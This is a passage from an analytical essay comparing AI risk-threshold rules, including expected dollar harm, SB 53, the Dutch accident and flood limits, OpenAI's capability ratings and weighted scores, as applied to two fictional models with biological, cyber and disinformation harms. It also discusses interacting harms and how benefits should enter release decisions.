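Model X adds 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. At $14 million per death, its yearly cost is

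10 × $14 million + $0.2 billion = $0.34 billion

Model Y's harms total at least $3 billion. This figure excludes any harm from its disinformation, because no one has estimated that harm in dollars.

Y costs more than X across a wide range of values for a life. X would cost more only if each death counted for more than $280 million, 20 times the government's figure. SB 53's implied rate of $20 million per casualty would raise X's cost to just $0.4 billion. Only the top of the range implied by OpenAI's definition of severe harm, $450 million, would make X the more costly model, at $4.7 billion.

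The same 20-fold change in the probability of an attack would also reverse the order, and that probability is much less certain than the value of a life. If the chance were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000, X would cost as much as Y. The top of Righetti's 90 percent range for the baseline chance of such an epidemic is 70 times the bottom. X would exceed the $1 billion limit at a chance of about 1 in 1,750. A company could therefore be confident that Y exceeds the limit, but not that X stays below it.

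A rule based on ratios would allow X's release for a different reason. Righetti's central estimate of the baseline chance is 0.15 percent a year, which X would raise to 0.16 percent. If the number of attempts stayed the same, attackers would succeed about 7 percent more often, far less than the doubling that Anterola and colleagues suggest as a possible biological threshold.

### The legal test and the Dutch accident limit

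SB 53 reverses the verdict from the dollar method because its limits apply to single incidents. An attack that kills 100,000 people is far above the limit of 50 casualties. Y's largest incident reaches only a twentieth of the $1 billion limit, and Y's yearly total doesn't count. But the law, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". If a court decided that a 1 in 10,000 chance was not material, neither model would pose a catastrophic risk under the law.

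The Dutch limit specifies a probability. For industrial sites, TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for an accident that kills at least one person. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. As with the nuclear limit described earlier, this gives 1 in 10 trillion a year for 100,000 deaths. X exceeds that by a factor of a billion, and would exceed the version that counts each death equally by a factor of 100,000.

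Y passes only on the assumption that its cyberattacks kill nobody. Because no incident exceeds $50 million, Y must cause at least 60 incidents a year. If each of those 60 had more than about a 1-in-60,000 chance of killing someone, for instance by delaying treatment at a hospital, Y would exceed the Dutch limit of 1 in 1,000 for a single death.

It is also debatable whether a limit for one industrial site should apply to a model used worldwide. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy*, the Dutch government first developed the limit for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to other hazardous sites. Authorities can accept a site above the limit, but they have to justify accepting any site, even one below it.

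A criterion for a whole country is a closer match. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed that the expected number of deaths a year, E(N), and its standard deviation, σ(N), should satisfy

E(N) + 3σ(N) ≤ 100β

The standard deviation is large when deaths come from rare disasters, so the rule is stricter about them. The policy factor β ranges from 100 for voluntary risks such as mountain climbing to 0.01 for risks imposed on people who get no benefit. For X, the standard deviation is about 1,000, so the left side is 10 + 3 × 1,000 = 3,010. For an involuntary risk with some benefit, β is 0.1 and the limit is 10, and X exceeds it by a factor of about 300.

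But that limit is for a country of about 17 million people. If regulators scaled it up in proportion to a world population of 8 billion, it would be about 4,700, and X would pass. If they also decided that the potential victims get no benefit from X, β would fall to 0.01 and the limit to 470, so X would fail again. Whether X passes therefore depends on which population regulators use and whether they think the potential victims benefit, neither of which has anything to do with the model's abilities.

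*How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch industrial limits give extra weight to large death tolls, while Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count deaths in proportion to their number. Under the flood approach, X's ten expected deaths would count the same as ten deaths in separate accidents.

Dutch regulators also found that different analysts can reach very different probabilities for the same site, so they prescribed a single risk model that leaves little room for interpretation. An AI regulator could do the same, so that two companies could not reach opposite verdicts on X just by modelling it differently. But a prescribed risk model gives analysts less scope to use what they know about a particular site or AI model.

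### Capability ratings

OpenAI's 2023 rule holds back both models because each has one high rating. But neither rating follows from the estimates of harm. If X helped only experts to make known weapons, it would probably be rated medium for CBRN, and OpenAI could then release it, even if the chance of an attack were still 1 in 10,000. Y could cause $3 billion in losses by helping many weak attackers a little, without being rated high for cyber.

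Given the same ratings, OpenAI's 2025 framework would instead require no safeguards for Y, because Y's cyber ability is below the High level and the framework no longer sets a threshold for persuasion. OpenAI could still restrict Y through its usage rules. Under the EU code, a company would have to assess Y for harmful manipulation, but the result would depend on where the company set its own risk tiers.

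### The weighted sum and the severity score

With the cyber weight fixed at 0.3, a biological weight of w leaves 0.7 − w for disinformation. The totals are

X = 80w + 20 × 0.3 + 10 × (0.7 − w) = 13 + 70w

Y = 0w + 60 × 0.3 + 70 × (0.7 − w) = 67 − 70w

The two models are equal when 140w = 54, so X becomes the worse model once w passes about 0.39. Two panels that chose 0.35 and 0.42 for w would rank the models in opposite orders, even though they might think they roughly agreed.

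The scores also contain hidden judgements. Y causes 15 times X's cyber losses but scores only three times as high. If scores were proportional to losses and Y kept its 60, X would score 4 for cyber and the order would reverse at a biological weight of 0.42. Each cyber point would then represent $50 million and, if biological scores were also proportional, each biological point would represent 0.125 expected deaths. With weights of 0.42 for biological harm and 0.3 for cyber harm, a biological point would count as much as 1.4 cyber points, or $70 million. One expected death would therefore count as much as $560 million in cyber losses, which is 40 times the value used in the dollar calculation. A panel could defend this as extra weight for a rare disaster, but it should know that it is making this choice.

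The definition of the worst case matters even more. In the earlier swing-weighting example, a biological score of 100 meant a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. On that scale, X would score 1 instead of 80, and no biological weight between 0 and 0.7 would make X worse than Y.

The biological attack barely affects X's severity score in the Delphi study. X has a 0.05 percent chance of causing the attack over five years, which would be level 4 harm. If the attack doesn't happen, X's worst cyber incidents are level 2, so its score is 0.9995 × 2 + 0.0005 × 4 = 2.001. Y scores 3 because its incidents reach up to $50 million. If experts added up the losses over five years instead, X's $1 billion would be level 4, and Y's $15 billion would fall in the gap between levels 4 and 5.

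### What the rules assume

| Rule | How it compares different harms | Weight on rare disasters | Can low harm in one domain offset high harm in another? | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm in dollars | A price per death | Proportional to probability and deaths | Yes | Zero unless someone prices it |
| Single-incident legal test | Two separate limits | High, since the test sets no minimum probability | No | Left out |
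| Dutch accident limit | Counts only deaths | Extra weight for large accidents | No | Left out |
| Highest-category rule | Treats equal ratings as equally serious | Depends on the capability levels | No | Included in 2023 |
| Separate gates | Doesn't compare them | Set within each domain | No | Only if it has a gate |
| Weighted sum | Weights | Depends on how scores treat probability | Yes | Included |
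| Severity score | Shared severity levels | Too little | Yes | Included |

If X caused ten separate deaths a year instead of a small chance of 100,000, its cost in dollars would stay the same, but the legal test would no longer cover it. If those deaths were independent, the left side of the Dutch national criterion would fall from 3,010 to about 19. The methods therefore disagree about X mostly because they treat rare disasters differently, and a more precise value of a statistical life would not settle the dispute.

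The verdict on Y depends on the unit of harm and the period over which losses are added up. If the same $3 billion came from two fully automated attacks that each destroyed $1.5 billion of property, expected harm would not change, but SB 53 would cover Y.

The weighted sum can favour X despite its biological score of 80 because its low scores for the other two harms compensate. With a biological weight of 0.3, X's total is 34. A company that also set a maximum of 50 for any one score would hold back both models, since Y scores 60 and 70 on two of the harms.

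Leaving out disinformation doesn't always change the result. Y fails the $1 billion limit on cyber losses alone, and adding a cost for disinformation could only make it look worse. But if Y's cyber losses were $0.3 billion, it would pass the limit and appear slightly safer than X. Both results would then depend on counting disinformation, Y's strongest harmful ability, as zero. A company that leaves out a harm can therefore rely on a failing result much more than on a passing one.

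### When a company needs a combined verdict

A company that hosts a model can usually restrict each domain separately. It can block X's help with biology without restricting the rest of the model. It can limit Y's hacking functions to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with some of GPT-6 Astra's, and watch for political campaigns that misuse the model. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists filtering, monitoring and phased access among the safeguards in the EU code.

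The multipliers that Anterola and colleagues assume give a rough idea of what this could achieve for Y. In their calculation, safety filters leave 58 percent of cyber harm, which would reduce Y's losses to about $1.7 billion. Vetted access leaves about 0.5 percent, or $15 million. Both figures depend on the mix of attackers, which could differ for Y. Neither safeguard affects Y's capacity to persuade, which the company would have to handle separately.

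Publishing the weights removes most of these choices, because everyone who downloads the model gets all its abilities. The company can still remove dangerous biological material from the training data first, but other people may be able to train the published model on that material. The company should therefore judge the abilities a skilled user could restore as well as those in the published version.

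Even then, separate gates are enough to reject a model that fails one of them. The total matters when a model passes every gate. Suppose a company allows at most $0.5 billion of added harm a year in each domain and $0.5 billion overall. X passes when released through a public interface, with $0.14 billion for biology and $0.2 billion for cyber. The paper assumes that downloadable weights double cyber harm, but it gives no multiplier for biology. If biological harm also doubled, the figures would be $0.28 billion for biology and $0.4 billion for cyber. X would still pass both gates, but its total of $0.68 billion would exceed the overall limit.

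A hosted model's security also needs to be judged against all the harms combined, because someone who steals the weights gets every ability at once. Restricting customers' access to the model's biology abilities doesn't reduce that risk.

The EU code requires a judgement before release on both each systemic risk and the overall level of risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The overall judgement may add little for a hosted model with strong safeguards in each domain, but it could change the decision for a model with downloadable weights.

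### Whether the harms add up

Adding the harms assumes that none of them affects the size of the others. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that this assumption could be badly wrong. He describes a future in which AI causes several harms that worsen one another and together lead to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

Some harms could feed directly into others. Cyberattacks, for example, could make it harder to keep knowledge about weapons secret. But Bales puts more emphasis on harms that weaken society's ability to respond to anything else:

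- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated attacks could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in Britain.
- Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in preventing it.
- Disinformation could stop people agreeing on what the problem is.

Disinformation might then do most of its damage by making other disasters worse. Separate estimates or gates for each domain would miss this.

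Bales claims only that such interactions are plausible enough to explore, and he doesn't measure them. He acknowledges that they can reduce harm, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents. He sets such cases aside because he is interested in how things could go severely wrong. His argument concerns the combined effects of AI over years or decades, so it is weak evidence about how much one more model would add.

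An example with the two fictional models shows when an interaction between their harms would matter. Suppose both are public, and Y's disinformation leads people to ignore health advice during an epidemic, raising the death toll from 100,000 to 120,000. If the chance of such an epidemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, the interaction adds two expected deaths a year. These are valued at $28 million, less than 1 percent of the models' combined annual cost of $3.34 billion.

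An interaction that makes the attack more likely can matter far more. If Y helps criminals steal restricted biological data, and this raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, expected deaths rise from 10 to 100. That adds $1.26 billion to the combined cost, bringing it to $4.6 billion.

It is then unclear which model the extra $1.26 billion in harm should be attributed to. If Y is already public, releasing X adds $1.6 billion, so X exceeds a $1 billion limit that it would meet alone. If X is already public, releasing Y adds $4.26 billion. Attributing the extra harm to both models counts it twice and gives a total of $5.86 billion. Bales warns about this kind of double counting but doesn't propose a way to divide the harm.

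Anterola and colleagues suggest a way to avoid double counting among cyberattacks. Analysts would draw a tree of possible attacks, estimate the probability of each final outcome given the links between the steps, and add up the harm from the outcomes. The same method could cover several domains, so that an epidemic made worse by disinformation would be counted as a single outcome. A company could start with the few interactions that change the probability of a disaster, since these seem to matter most in the example.

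### Where benefits enter

None of the verdicts so far reflects the models' benefits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could set looser thresholds for activities with greater benefits, but they acknowledge that scientific advances are difficult to weigh against harms such as disinformation.

Suppose X brings benefits of $2 billion a year and Y brings $5 billion. After subtracting the measured harms, X is worth $1.66 billion and Y $2 billion. Y is now better by $0.34 billion, so X would be better if Y's disinformation did more harm than that. The price put on disinformation made no difference under the $1 billion limit, but here it can decide which model is preferable.

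Dividing benefits by harms gives a different answer, because X yields about $5.90 of benefit per dollar of harm and Y only about $1.70. A ratio suits a regulator that wants as much benefit as possible from a fixed amount of permitted harm, while subtracting harms from benefits shows which model leaves society better off overall.

Maritime regulators use a ratio of this kind. They used airline revenues to calculate aviation's economic benefit per death, then applied the result to shipping. If the required benefit were $1 billion per expected death (an invented figure), X would need $10 billion in revenue to be acceptable, while Y would need none because it causes no deaths. Koessler and her co-authors object that revenue may not reflect many of AI's social benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

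A company that only checks whether a model's total benefits exceed its total harms can also end up releasing a capability that does more harm than good, even when it could block that capability. Suppose only $0.1 billion of X's $2 billion in benefits comes from its help with biology. Releasing all of X would give a net benefit of $1.66 billion. Blocking the help with biology completely would remove $0.1 billion in benefits and $0.14 billion in harm, raising the net benefit to $1.70 billion. If X's weights were downloadable, the company might not be able to block that help, and comparing the totals would make more sense.

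Many industries set a limit on risk that no activity may exceed. Below it, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under this rule, if filters for Y cost $0.2 billion a year and prevented about $1.3 billion in losses, a company would have to install them even if Y's risk were already below the limit.

Benefits and harms may also fall on different people. X's users would get most of its benefits, while many victims of an epidemic might never have used it. The Dutch approach to flood risk deals with this by applying the strictest of three tests: one for the risk to any individual, one for accidents with many deaths, and one for economic costs and benefits. If everyone in the world were equally exposed, X would add about 1 in 800 million to each person's yearly risk of death, far below the Dutch limit of 1 in a million for people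 near industrial sites. It would still fail the industrial limit for large accidents, however much money it made. Y's $3 billion in losses would count only in the economic test, where large enough benefits could justify them.
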